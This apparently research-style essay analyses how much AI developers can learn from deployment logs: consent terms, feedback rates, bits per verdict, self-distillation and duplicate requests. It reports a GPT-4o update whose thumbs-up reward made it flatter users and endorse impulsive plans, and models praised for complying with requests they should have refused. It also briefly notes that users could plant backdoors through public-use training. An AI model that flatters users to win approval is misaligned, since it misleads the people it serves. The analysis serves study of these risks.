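The recent changes have given developers more consumer data. Anthropic used to train on chats only if users opted in, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until October 8, 2025 to choose whether to allow training on their chats. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The change also covered programming sessions in Claude Code on personal plans.

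GitHub announced its own change on March 25 in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). The records can include the suggestions a programmer accepted or edited, the surrounding code, and how the programmer moved around the project. GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft employees, and it reports that programmers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages. GitHub doesn't say how large the increase was, but it is direct evidence that records of ordinary work can improve a model. GitHub also promises not to pass the data to outside model providers, so when a Copilot user works with another company's model, the session can help improve Microsoft's models but not the model that was used.

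Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) allow the company to use unpaid traffic, but not paid traffic, to improve its products. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, it may use neither. A later version also excludes free traffic from customers who have set up billing. Google gives similar protection to business users of Workspace, its office software.

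DeepSeek's position is the hardest to determine. Its privacy policy of February 2026 allows training on what users type, but doesn't cover the users of apps that other companies build on its API. *Does DeepSeek Train on API Data?*, a blog post by cncsmonster that compares DeepSeek's documents, found an opt-out switch for consumers but no matching promise for API customers.

None of the five companies has published the share of users who opt out, though Anthropic must know its own figure because it made every active user choose. A small share of users could account for a large share of the useful work. A professional programmer who runs agents all day probably has more reason to opt out than someone who asks for a recipe once a month.

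### Models on other companies' servers

Developers have less access to the data from open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, so a company with suitable chips can run the model and sell access to it without sending the developer anything. In the week of November 9, 2026, open-weight models handled 73 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, up from 31 per cent in the first week of December 2025. The number of companies running models for the platform grew from 78 to 131.

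Some developers host their own open-weight models, so they do receive part of that 73 per cent. The token share also overstates the commercial importance of open-weight traffic. Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, accounted for 27 per cent of the tokens but nearly three quarters of the spending on OpenRouter, so they cost about eight times as much per token. Customers presumably pay the higher price for work they care about more. But this is API traffic, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google normally can't train on API traffic that customers pay for.

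Others may be able to train on records that the developer never sees. A hosting company with its customers' permission could train its own version of an open-weight model, and so could a customer who had saved the logs. But each would have only a fraction of the fleet's experience. If 131 hosts divided the traffic evenly, each would have less than 1 per cent of it. For a single host, N in the formula would be the number of copies that host runs instead of the number running everywhere.

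### Paying for permission

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel expects developers to press for more data once models improve mainly through use. They may subsidize customers who allow training, especially on difficult and economically important work, much as Google gives away search. They may also withhold their best models from companies that refuse.

OpenAI already offers a modest subsidy to eligible API customers who share their traffic. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* (2025), the offer began in December 2024 and provides up to 1 million free tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones.

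This offer is unlikely to bring in much of the work Patel has in mind. The average agent conversation on OpenRouter processes about 9.7 million tokens, so the larger allowance would cover roughly one such conversation a day. The newest models on the list are from the GPT-5.6 family, although OpenAI now also sells GPT-6 models. Enterprise customers can't share their inputs and outputs, and OpenAI asks everyone else to leave out sensitive, confidential or proprietary information. A company following this rule would have to withhold most of its contracts, accounts and customer files.

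Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests how companies might respond to pressure. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that from June 9, even customers with zero-retention agreements had to let their prompts and answers be stored for 30 days to use the company's strongest models. The data was stored to detect misuse that shows up only across many requests, and the condition gave Anthropic no right to train on it.

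Many companies, particularly in regulated industries, still found Anthropic's data retention requirement hard to accept. On August 19, OpenAI announced in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would keep offering zero data retention and was testing automated checks that didn't expose the content to its staff. Axios contrasted this with Anthropic's requirement in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic was backing away from the requirement, as Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

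Anthropic retreated only partly. According to its *Covered Models* (2026), the 30-day rule remains the default, but eligible companies can temporarily use zero retention with the generally available models. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, which lets companies keep the logs in their own cloud storage, and repeats Anthropic's commitment never to train on business data without explicit permission. If these customers wouldn't accept temporary storage even for access to the best models, they would probably resist a demand for training rights more strongly, at least while a competitor offers better terms.

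Confidentiality is the most obvious reason to refuse. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned business users in *DeepSeek* (2025) that confidential material used in training could later become public. Banks and law firms also have duties to their own clients, and some rules limit who may see a document. Universities have similar worries about code. WSU's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) allows staff to use a personal Copilot plan on the university's code only with written approval and with training turned off.

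Patel emphasizes that companies could become dependent on one supplier. Today a programmer can start a project with one company's agent and finish it with another's. Once a model has spent months learning how a business works, switching would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a replacement, so the developer could raise its prices. He thinks companies will foresee this but may accept it, because the alternative is a model that doesn't improve with use.

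A company could let a private copy of the model learn from its work but refuse to have those lessons merged into the shared model. A bank would then get an agent trained on its procedures without sharing them with its competitors. Patel acknowledges that merging customers' separate copies is a harder technical problem than updating one of them, and expects developers to solve it. Developers would still need customers' consent to merge the copies, and without it each copy would learn from only one company's tasks.

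Private copies would mainly suit large companies. Patel calculates that a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its chips efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 sequences at once. One person running a private copy might need over 100 times as much computing power for the same work. Individuals and small businesses would therefore have a financial reason to stay with the shared model, and perhaps to let it learn from them.

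As Patel notes, any training on public use also risks letting users plant backdoors or other harmful behaviour in the shared model.

### Estimating the usable share

There are no published opt-out or filtering rates, so the next table estimates the usable share from assumptions. It covers a developer that runs a closed model on its own servers. The first four rows are assumptions, and the last two follow from them.

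| Share of tasks | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that come from consumer accounts | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Consumer tasks left after opt-outs, temporary chats and deletions | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Business and API tasks with permission to train | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| Permitted records left after privacy and quality filtering | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Usable share of all tasks | 3% | 16% | 53% |
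| Full-time workers' worth of tasks needed to match one learner | 33,000 | 6,400 | 1,900 |

In the middle case, consumers who allow training supply 30 per cent of all tasks (40 per cent times 75 per cent), and businesses add 1.2 per cent. Filtering removes half of this total, leaving about 16 per cent of all tasks. The last row assumes a sample-efficiency gap of 1,000 and that every usable record teaches something. To learn a job as fast as one person, the fleet would then need to handle as many tasks in that job as 6,400 full-time workers do.

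A developer of an open-weight model could keep and train on less of the record. If its own servers handled a quarter of the model's traffic, the middle estimate would fall from 16 to 4 per cent.

In the earlier example, one model on OpenRouter handled between 1,600 and 8,100 workers' worth of tasks in one skill. All its traffic comes through an API, so the estimate needs a lower usable share. With the middle assumptions, 2 per cent of those tasks come with permission and half of them survive filtering, which leaves 1 per cent usable. The fleet would then learn between 12 and 63 times more slowly than a person at a gap of 1,000, and between 1.6 and 8 times as fast as a person at a gap of 10.

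Google may be closer to the high case, since its API handled only about a quarter of its tokens in May. Its models processed 57 trillion new tokens that month, by the lowest earlier estimate. If Google could use its search records on the same terms as its chatbot records, in the high case it could keep and train on about 30 trillion of those tokens, as much text as the assumed training corpus.

The average share of usable records can be misleading for a particular skill, however, because the records developers can't use are mainly of professional work. Students' essays and hobby programming mostly come from personal accounts, while credit analysis at a bank comes almost entirely from accounts whose terms forbid training. A developer could have trillions of usable tokens but hardly any records of the jobs that businesses would pay most to automate.

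A developer can fill some of these gaps with data from its own staff's use of the model, which doesn't require a customer's permission. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for four months before releasing it. Internal use helps most with programming and AI research, and less with work that AI companies seldom do.

Developers can also learn where a model fails without training on what customers wrote. Even for paid API traffic, Google collects error reports and measures of quality and performance. A developer might learn from such data that agents often fail at a certain kind of task, and could then hire experts or build practice environments for it. The reply to Patel proposes much the same mechanism.

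## How much a recorded task teaches

A developer that is allowed to train on a session still needs a feedback signal, which is anything that shows whether the model did well. If an agent posts an invoice to the wrong account and the bookkeeper moves it, the record contains both the mistake and the correction. If the bookkeeper just closes the window, the record doesn't show whether the entry was right.

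### What users leave in the record

The most direct signal is a rating, such as a thumbs up or down under an answer. Accepted and rejected edits, which Cursor trains on, take no extra effort from the user. In a conversation, the user may next correct the answer, rephrase the request or thank the model. Some tasks also produce evidence of success, such as a program that passes its tests or a support ticket that the customer never reopens. Very often the user doesn't respond, which can mean that they got what they wanted or that they gave up.

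Users rarely rate a model's answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 programmers who used Google's internal coding assistant. The programmers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 per cent. Nam and colleagues then used a language model to classify the mood of each message that followed an answer. It detected a positive or negative mood in about 8 per cent of turns, with roughly seven negative for every positive. In a sample that people also labelled, the model's labels matched theirs 75 per cent of the time. But mood is only indirect evidence of whether an answer was right, because a programmer can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with one that contains a subtle mistake.

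Corrections are more common than ratings. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) studied a public collection of a million conversations with 25 chatbots. In two thirds of them, the user sent only one message. The researchers read 223 of the longer conversations and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them.

| What the user did | Cases |
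|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for something the answer should have included | 24 |
| Pointed out a mistake and explained how to fix it | 18 |
| Pointed out a mistake without explaining | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the model | 9 |

If that sample is typical, about 35 per cent of the longer conversations contain feedback, or 12 per cent of all conversations. The count depends heavily on how feedback is defined. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled every follow-up message in 34 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats with OpenAI's GPT models, and found feedback in 30 of the 34 users' second messages. It counted requests such as adding a label to a chart's axis, which may be a complaint about the first chart or just the next step in the work.

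Developers need software to find the feedback in millions of conversations, and the software makes many mistakes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model that marked 134 passages as feedback, 58 of them correctly, and missed 43 of the 101 real cases. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini with a better prompt. When it had to label whole conversations, 61 per cent of the messages it marked contained feedback, but it found only 36 per cent of all the messages that contained feedback. Both models are old, and newer ones probably do better, but some errors will remain because the human labellers also disagreed with one another fairly often.

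Even genuine feedback may be too vague to use. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check whether feedback was relevant to the answer, identified a problem, was specific and suggested what to change. Feedback met all four criteria in 50.4 per cent of tasks in a set of real conversations, compared with 97.0 per cent in a set with simulated users. Many experiments on learning from users rely on simulated ones, so their results are likely to be too optimistic.

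### At most one bit per verdict

A verdict of pass or fail carries little information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes a share p of its tasks, each verdict carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

| Pass rate | Average information per verdict |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |
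| 99.9% | 0.01 bits |

The average combines passes and failures, which carry very different amounts of information. At a 99 per cent pass rate, a pass carries only 0.014 bits because it was likely, while a failure carries 6.6 bits. A million such tasks would yield about 81,000 bits, more than four fifths of them from the 10,000 failures. A large fleet therefore has an advantage if its developer can find the failures, much as Waymo searches its recordings for rare events.

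Verdicts on harder tasks carry more information. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours, and at that rate a verdict carries almost one bit. But people mostly give agents work they expect them to manage, as METR noticed among its own staff, so the average verdict from deployment probably carries much less.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares such verdicts with pretraining. He estimates that a token of pretraining text can teach a model up to 16 bits at the start and about 3 bits for most of the training run. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a single verdict, which gives it less than 0.0001 bits per token, or less than a millionth of a bit if the task takes a million tokens. Ord concludes that reinforcement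 learning gives a model between 1,000 and a million times less information to learn from per hour of training than pretraining does.

By the earlier estimate, the average agent conversation on OpenRouter brings in about 75,000 new tokens from outside the model. At 3 bits per token, predicting them could teach the model up to 225,000 bits, while a verdict on the whole conversation adds at most one. But the verdict is about the job itself, whereas most of the 225,000 bits describe the customer's files, and a model could learn them all without getting better at the job.

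Ord's comparison gives an upper limit on what a model could learn, and real training may fall short of it in either case. Partial marks can convey more than one bit. He also grants that success at a task nearly always matters to the person who wanted it done, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment rarely matters. He thinks reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow skills very well, though it gives a model less breadth than pretraining does. If he is right, a fleet that learns from verdicts will improve mostly at the tasks customers bring.

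Patel had made a similar argument about information per sample, but in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* he suggests that learning less from each sample may be an advantage. Reinforcement learning changes the model only as much as needed to get the right outcome. A model that learns on the job needs changes to be small, because large ones could overwrite what it has already learned.

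*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that the few bits from reinforcement learning have such a large effect because all of them concern the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to any given task and acts as noise. The essay's evidence is that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which pretraining never does, and that it works better than training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, even though imitation provides a signal on every token.

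The essay accepts that reinforcement learning supplies few bits of information, and concludes that it can make small, precise changes to a model but couldn't teach it a language from scratch. In deployment, verdicts should therefore help make a half-learned skill reliable but do little to teach an unfamiliar trade.

Ord's comparison counts the computing power needed to generate each attempt. Deployment removes that requirement, because the computing power was already used to serve the customer. But the records become less useful as they age. According to the same essay, reinforcement learning of language models becomes unstable even when the software that generates the attempts and the software that trains on them differ by tiny rounding errors, and the mismatch is far larger when the attempts come from a model three versions old.

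### Why a model's own output isn't enough

Without feedback, training a model on everything it has written leaves it where it started, apart from some random drift. If a model opens 70 per cent of its emails with "Hello" and 30 per cent with "Dear", its logs will contain the two greetings in about those proportions, and a copy trained to predict the logs will learn to use them at about the same rates.

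The same is true of everything the model writes. Training on an output y changes the weights in the direction that makes y more likely, which is the gradient of log P(y). Averaged over the model's own outputs, these changes cancel:

Σ P(y) × ∇ log P(y) = Σ ∇P(y) = ∇ Σ P(y) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of a model's outputs must add up to one, so raising each in proportion to how often that output occurs leaves them all unchanged. Training can improve the model only if something separates the good outputs from the bad ones.

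Training on logs from a different model makes the trained model more like the one that wrote them. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to imitate the answers that older GPT models had given in WildChat conversations. Users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of those conversations. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the trained model's win rate fell from 37.9 to 18.9 per cent. A developer that trains its next model to imitate its current one faces a milder form of this problem.

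An agent's logs also contain file contents, error messages and test results. The model didn't write these, so they add outside information, which is why programming logs are worth more than most. The only option left is for the model to judge its own work when nothing in the record shows the result.

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested how long a model can keep improving by training on its own attempts at tasks. Each day, a small model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights, attempted 30 shopping tasks on WebShop, a simulated online store. A judge chose which attempts were good enough to learn from, and the model trained on those overnight. Each morning, Kongsilp tested it on 50 shopping tasks that were never used for practice and scored it from 0 to 100. Kongsilp repeated this over many "lives", each starting from the same original model.

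| Who chose the lessons | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The store's own scoring program | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | 27 |
| The model itself, after reading the user's reaction | 23 |
| No learning | 14 |

At first, the model that judged itself did nearly as well as the one with true scores. It reached 55 by day 7, then got worse. In a year-long version, models that judged themselves and also read the user's reaction peaked at an average of 52 around day 6 and finished the year at 5. A model that learned from the true scores stayed between 55 and 64.

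These results come from tiny models, and a frontier model would surely judge its own work more accurately. The task also leaves little to learn, since most of the improvement came from finishing purchases rather than choosing better products. Even so, the early gains show that short trials of self-judgement can mislead, because a developer that stopped measuring after a week would have considered the method a success.

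### Learning from a reply without a rating

A verdict on a long session doesn't reveal which step went wrong, but a user's reply often does. If someone asks for a more formal email, the trouble lies in the casual words. Self-distillation uses such replies to correct individual words, without a rating or a stronger model. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply it as follows:

1. The developer takes from the record a conversation, the model's answer and the user's next message.

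2. The model reads the conversation without that message and computes how likely it was to write each token of the answer.

3. The same model reads the conversation again, with the user's message added as a hint, and computes the probabilities of the same tokens. This better-informed version serves as the teacher.

4. Training raises the probability of tokens that the teacher finds more likely and lowers the probability of those it finds less likely.

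The signal for each token is

log(probability with the reply ÷ probability without it)

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers yes and adds that water is wet, and the user complains. When the complaint is included in the model's context, the extra words become much less likely. For example, if the probability of the first extra word dropped from 50 to 5 per cent, its signal would be log(0.1), or about −2.3. The probability of the correct "yes" would hardly change. The next time someone asks for a one-word answer, the model is more likely to stop after one word, even without the complaint in its context.

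If the user moves on to an unrelated request, such as a multiplication problem, the teacher's probabilities barely differ from the student's, so the model learns almost nothing from the exchange. This helps with real logs because many replies contain no feedback and software is poor at finding the ones that do.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations containing about 50,000 replies. They compared a random set of conversations with a set of the same size, about 3 per cent of WildChat, that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback.

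| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and programming requests | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are real but small, and on random conversations they are mostly in instruction following. Raw logs helped even though other models wrote the answers in them, which is encouraging. But a professional writer who received 50,000 replies would surely improve by more than a couple of points.

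Learning one user's preferences took far less data. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, a judge preferred Qwen3-4B's answers to the untrained model's more than 85 per cent of the time. After 200 exchanges, the rate was above 95 per cent. In another test, a model learned three compatible preferences in turn and kept the earlier ones.

This result counts against the view that changing a model's weights always takes enormous amounts of data. It also fits the argument that reinforcement learning works when the new behavior is close to what a model can already do, because this model could already write a short, casual summary and only had to learn when to do it. The experiment doesn't test larger changes, such as learning how a bank assesses loans.

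Patel favours these methods partly because they don't need a checkable result. But he notes that once the model has made a mistake, the rest of its work follows from that mistake, and the teacher's assessment of steps it would never have reached itself isn't very useful. One proposed remedy is for the teacher to rewrite the record from the mistake onwards. A more basic limit is that the teacher is the same model, so it can pass on only what it extracted from the reply.

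### Learning from part of a reply

A user's reply can combine a correction with a personal preference and a new request. If a model learned all of it as a general rule, one user's preference for cooking analogies could put them into everyone's answers. This matters most for a shared model, because every copy would have the same habit.

Li and colleagues therefore split each user's reply into parts before training. They used the model itself to sort the parts of 15,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. Qwen3-8B classed only 19.4 per cent of the parts as corrections that any good answer would have needed, and which therefore belonged in the model's default behaviour. It classed another 42.9 per cent as optional refinements and the remaining 37.7 per cent as offering nothing reliable to learn.

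The method trains two adapters, small sets of extra weights that leave the original ones unchanged. One learns the corrections by self-distillation. The other classifies each draft answer by whether an optional refinement would suit it. In every test, fewer than 20 per cent of answers were classified as suitable.

With simulated feedback, the method raised Qwen3-8B's average score on new requests from 49.2 to 55.9. Self-distillation on whole replies raised it only to 49.6. Imitating improved answers lowered it to 48.6, and training on pairs of better and worse answers lowered it to 47.8. Systems that stored past conversations and looked them up also scored slightly below the untrained model.

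The gains were smaller with real feedback. Ministral 3, a 14-billion-weight model, improved by 3.8 points at following exact instructions and 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, while its knowledge score barely changed. On held-out questions from the same kind of conversations, its win rate against the original logged answers rose by only about one point. Li and colleagues think the large share of unusable feedback may partly explain this.

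### Lessons outside the weights

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and have the model write down lessons for later copies to read. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested Spark, their company's system for doing this, on 97 simulated customer service tasks at a bank. The agent could search about 700 policy documents. It tried each task four times, and after each attempt it received feedback and wrote a short rule that it could look up in later attempts.

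| Mistral Large, an open-weight model | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 13 |
| Memory, with a pass-or-fail verdict | 10.3% | 16 |
| Memory, with the correct steps after a failure | 17.0% | 32 |

The difference between the last two rows is consistent with the information limit, since a failing verdict rules out only one of many approaches, while a list of the correct steps gives the model the solution. Of the 84 tasks that the model never solved without memory, it solved 5 with the help of the verdict and 22 with the help of the correct steps. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, improved from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent with corrections.

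Each model also benefited from the rules the other had written. Mistral Large reached 28.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5's rules, compared with 17.0 per cent with its own. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8 to 31.4 per cent with rules from Mistral Large, a much weaker model. This is direct evidence that one copy's experience can help another without any training.

However, the benefit seems to have been limited to repeated tasks. The model tried all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so by the end of the first round its memory held rules from dozens of other tasks. Its success rate in that round was still about the same as without memory. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, whose tasks mostly depend on separate rules. The feedback was always correct, and they ran each condition only once.

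*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) tests how well an agent learns when feedback is less dependable. The agent normally received a score and a comment on each task, and after 300 pieces of feedback its score on new tasks rose from 21.3 to 32.6. It still reached 29.0 when the comments on 80 per cent of tasks were misleading, and it reached 29.1 when it received scores without comments.

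This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. A version that built its grading criteria without anchoring them in users' feedback reached 28.2, so most of the gain didn't depend on what users wrote. The misleading comments also left the numerical scores intact, so the agent could still learn from those.

### When the signal misleads

A large fleet can overcome random errors. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two ways of answering works better, and a quarter of its verdicts are wrong in both directions. The errors halve the apparent difference between the two, so it needs about four times as many records to detect it. In general, with an error rate e, the number of records grows by a factor of about

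1 ÷ (1 − 2e)²

A company with millions of conversations a day can make up for a factor of four by collecting more records, but this doesn't correct errors that all point the same way. If users approve of flattering wrong answers more often than blunt correct ones, more records only make the developer more certain of the wrong conclusion.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Together with other changes, this appeared to have weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

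Before the release, the update had done well in automated tests, and users in a limited trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. The trial couldn't have revealed the problem, because it measured users' approval, which was also what had caused the problem.

Other signals are also biased. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) reports on chatbots whose developers selected answers by how users had responded. Selecting for answers that got any reply produced the most controversial messages, presumably because provocative messages tend to draw replies. A signal that combined long replies with joyful ones cut the share of controversial messages from 17 to 8.5 per cent. Liu and colleagues found that users in chat logs sometimes praised models that had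 given in to requests they should have refused.

Developers can choose feedback signals that reflect users' long-term satisfaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on "Love" reactions, a heart that users can attach to an answer. These reactions are rare but correlate with long-term satisfaction. Training on them helps discourage answers that please users at first but disappoint them later, though it doesn't help when users never discover that an answer was wrong.

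Politeness causes a similar problem. In a later experiment, Kongsilp gave the simulated shoppers more natural manners and had a separate model judge from their reactions which attempts the agent should learn from. When one shopper wanted loafers and the agent bought nothing, the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judging model gave the attempt full marks. Three of the five lives each learned from between one and three such failures on their first night. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered.

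Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict. In recorded reactions, the share of polite failures mistaken for successes fell from 15.8 to 1.0 per cent. But the stricter judge accepted only about two lessons a day, a tenth of what the true scores allowed. Four of the five new lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but only between 9 and 22 by day 60. Nearly all of their lessons were correct, and Kongsilp doesn't know why they declined.

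The last experiment used customer service tasks in which the customer couldn't see whether the agent had changed the booking correctly. The judge interpreted the customers' reactions well, and their thanks were sincere, but 80 per cent of the attempts it accepted were failures. Learning from the judge's verdicts lowered the average success rate of a somewhat larger model, with 1.7 billion weights, from 23 to 4 per cent in 30 days. Learning from true results also lowered it, to 13 per cent, perhaps because about three quarters of those lessons came from airline bookings.

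One bad example can ruin a model that learns from only a handful each night, but it would hardly matter in a fleet's much larger batches. Larger batches would not reduce the harm from systematic errors, or from customers approving work they don't know is wrong. For example, a client who thanks an agent for a tax return may learn of a mistake only when the tax office writes, long after the approval has entered the training data.

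### The share of tasks that can teach

The next table uses these frequencies to extend the running estimate of q, the share of tasks that teach the model something. It starts from the middle estimate that a developer may keep and train on 16 per cent of tasks, and compares ordinary chats with programming tasks where tests or error messages reveal the result.

| | Chats | Programming with tests | Status |
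|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with usable records | 16% | 16% | estimated from assumptions |
| Of these, tasks with feedback | 12% | 60% | chats estimated, programming assumed |
| Of these, tasks with feedback good enough to use | 50% | 80% | chats measured on another set, programming assumed |
| Share of all tasks that can teach | 1% | 8% | calculated |
| Full-time workers' worth of tasks needed to match one learner, at a gap of 1,000 | 104,000 | 13,000 | calculated |

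The figures for chats come from two different collections of conversations, so their product is only a rough estimate. It may be too low for self-distillation, which can learn a little from replies that a stricter filter would discard, and too high for professional work, where a reply can be specific but wrong.

If the gap were 10 instead, about 1,000 workers' worth of chats or 130 workers' worth of programming would match one learner. The gap is probably near 10 for a model that picks up a user's style in 50 exchanges. A gap of 1,000 or more is more plausible for a skill the model can barely perform, and a pass-or-fail result is least informative for such a skill because nearly every attempt fails.

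## How much of the experience repeats itself

The estimates so far count each teachable task in full, even if a thousand users brought the same one. A fleet's experience can repeat itself in three ways. Many users may ask for the same thing, such as a polite email declining an invitation. Identical copies may tackle a problem the same way and make the same mistake, so a thousand attempts test only one approach. And a familiar situation may recur with its usual result, like a monthly invoice that agents have always posted correctly.

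A developer can delete duplicate requests before training. Deletion doesn't help when copies of a model act alike, because the data contains no record of the approaches that none of them tried. Routine successes do little harm but also teach very little, because an expected success adds almost no information.

### Duplicate requests in chat logs

Researchers who study public chat logs usually remove repeated material first, and their counts show how common it is. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the *WildChat* log by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) reports that removing near-duplicates cut WildChat almost in half. Many of the repeats are templates with small variations, and *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) mentions one template that appears in 81,196 conversations.

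A later release, WildChat-4.8M, is even more repetitive. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a filter for repeated phrases removed three quarters of the dataset's English conversations. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) describes similar cleaning of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a 2023 log from a free chatbot site. The exact prompt "Write a single dot and wait for my prompt" appeared in that log almost 1,000 times. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) covers more recent requests to Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models.

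The next table uses these counts to extend the running estimate for chats, in which about 1 per cent of tasks can teach the model something. The first three columns of figures are measured or follow directly from measurements. The last column is an estimate that assumes a sample-efficiency gap of 1,000 and the same rate of feedback in duplicates as in other chats. Before any duplicates are removed, the estimate is 104,000.

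| Log | Before removal | After removal | Share left | Full-time workers' worth of chats needed to match one learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2024–25 | 197,217 | about 157,500 | 80% | 130,000 |
| WildChat | 990,000 | 520,000 | 53% | 198,000 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, English | 777,000 | 295,000 | 38% | 274,000 |
| WildChat-4.8M, English | 1,016,665 | 247,830 | 24% | 427,000 |

The shares differ partly because the researchers used different filters. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that 6 per cent of a sample of 13,197 WildChat prompts were exact duplicates, but 31 per cent were duplicates under a looser test that allows small differences in wording.

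Some of the repetition comes from software rather than people. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traces surges in WildChat-4.8M to programs that sent huge numbers of prompts with the same template, for jobs such as translation. That traffic is part of what a fleet handles, but it exaggerates how often people ask for the same thing. Text filters, however, miss repeated requests that are worded entirely differently, so even the Arena figure may understate how much the lessons overlap.

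Popular requests can still be useful to a developer, because they help predict what users will ask next. Of the Arena prompts from December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports an experiment in which a 7-billion-weight model trained on no Arena data won 23.5 per cent of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on a set of hard Arena prompts. When Arena data made up 70 per cent of the training mix, the model won 49.9 per cent. The Arena data did not improve anything else the experiment measured, and the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5 to 65.9.

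People's requests also change over time. Russian prompts grew from 1 per cent of Arena traffic in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024, and the share of maths, programming and longer conversations rose too. Deployed models therefore keep receiving some requests unlike those in the previous year's logs.

### The effective number of episodes

Deleting duplicates removes only episodes that are nearly identical, but most overlap is partial. For example, two agents that repair different programs may both learn to check for a missing file, while the rest of what they learn differs.

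Survey researchers have a similar problem. A pollster who interviews 50 neighbours on one street learns less about a town than one who interviews 50 people from all over it. The statistician Leslie Kish published the usual correction in 1965, and *GYROval* (2026) gives it in the form that survey researchers use. Applied to episodes, it yields the effective number of episodes, meaning how many fully independent ones would teach as much as a larger set of similar ones:

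effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of episodes and r is the average correlation between pairs of episodes (not the r in the formula for learning speed). Every episode counts in full if r is 0, and all of them together count as one if r is 1.

The formula comes from comparing the variances of two averages. Suppose each result has variance σ², a measure of how widely results scatter. The average of m independent results then has variance σ² ÷ m. For n results in which every pair has correlation r, the n(n − 1) ordered pairs add to the scatter, and the average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

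| Episodes | Effective number if r = 0.001 | Effective number if r = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 5,000 |
| 1 million | 999 | 9,901 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 9,999 |

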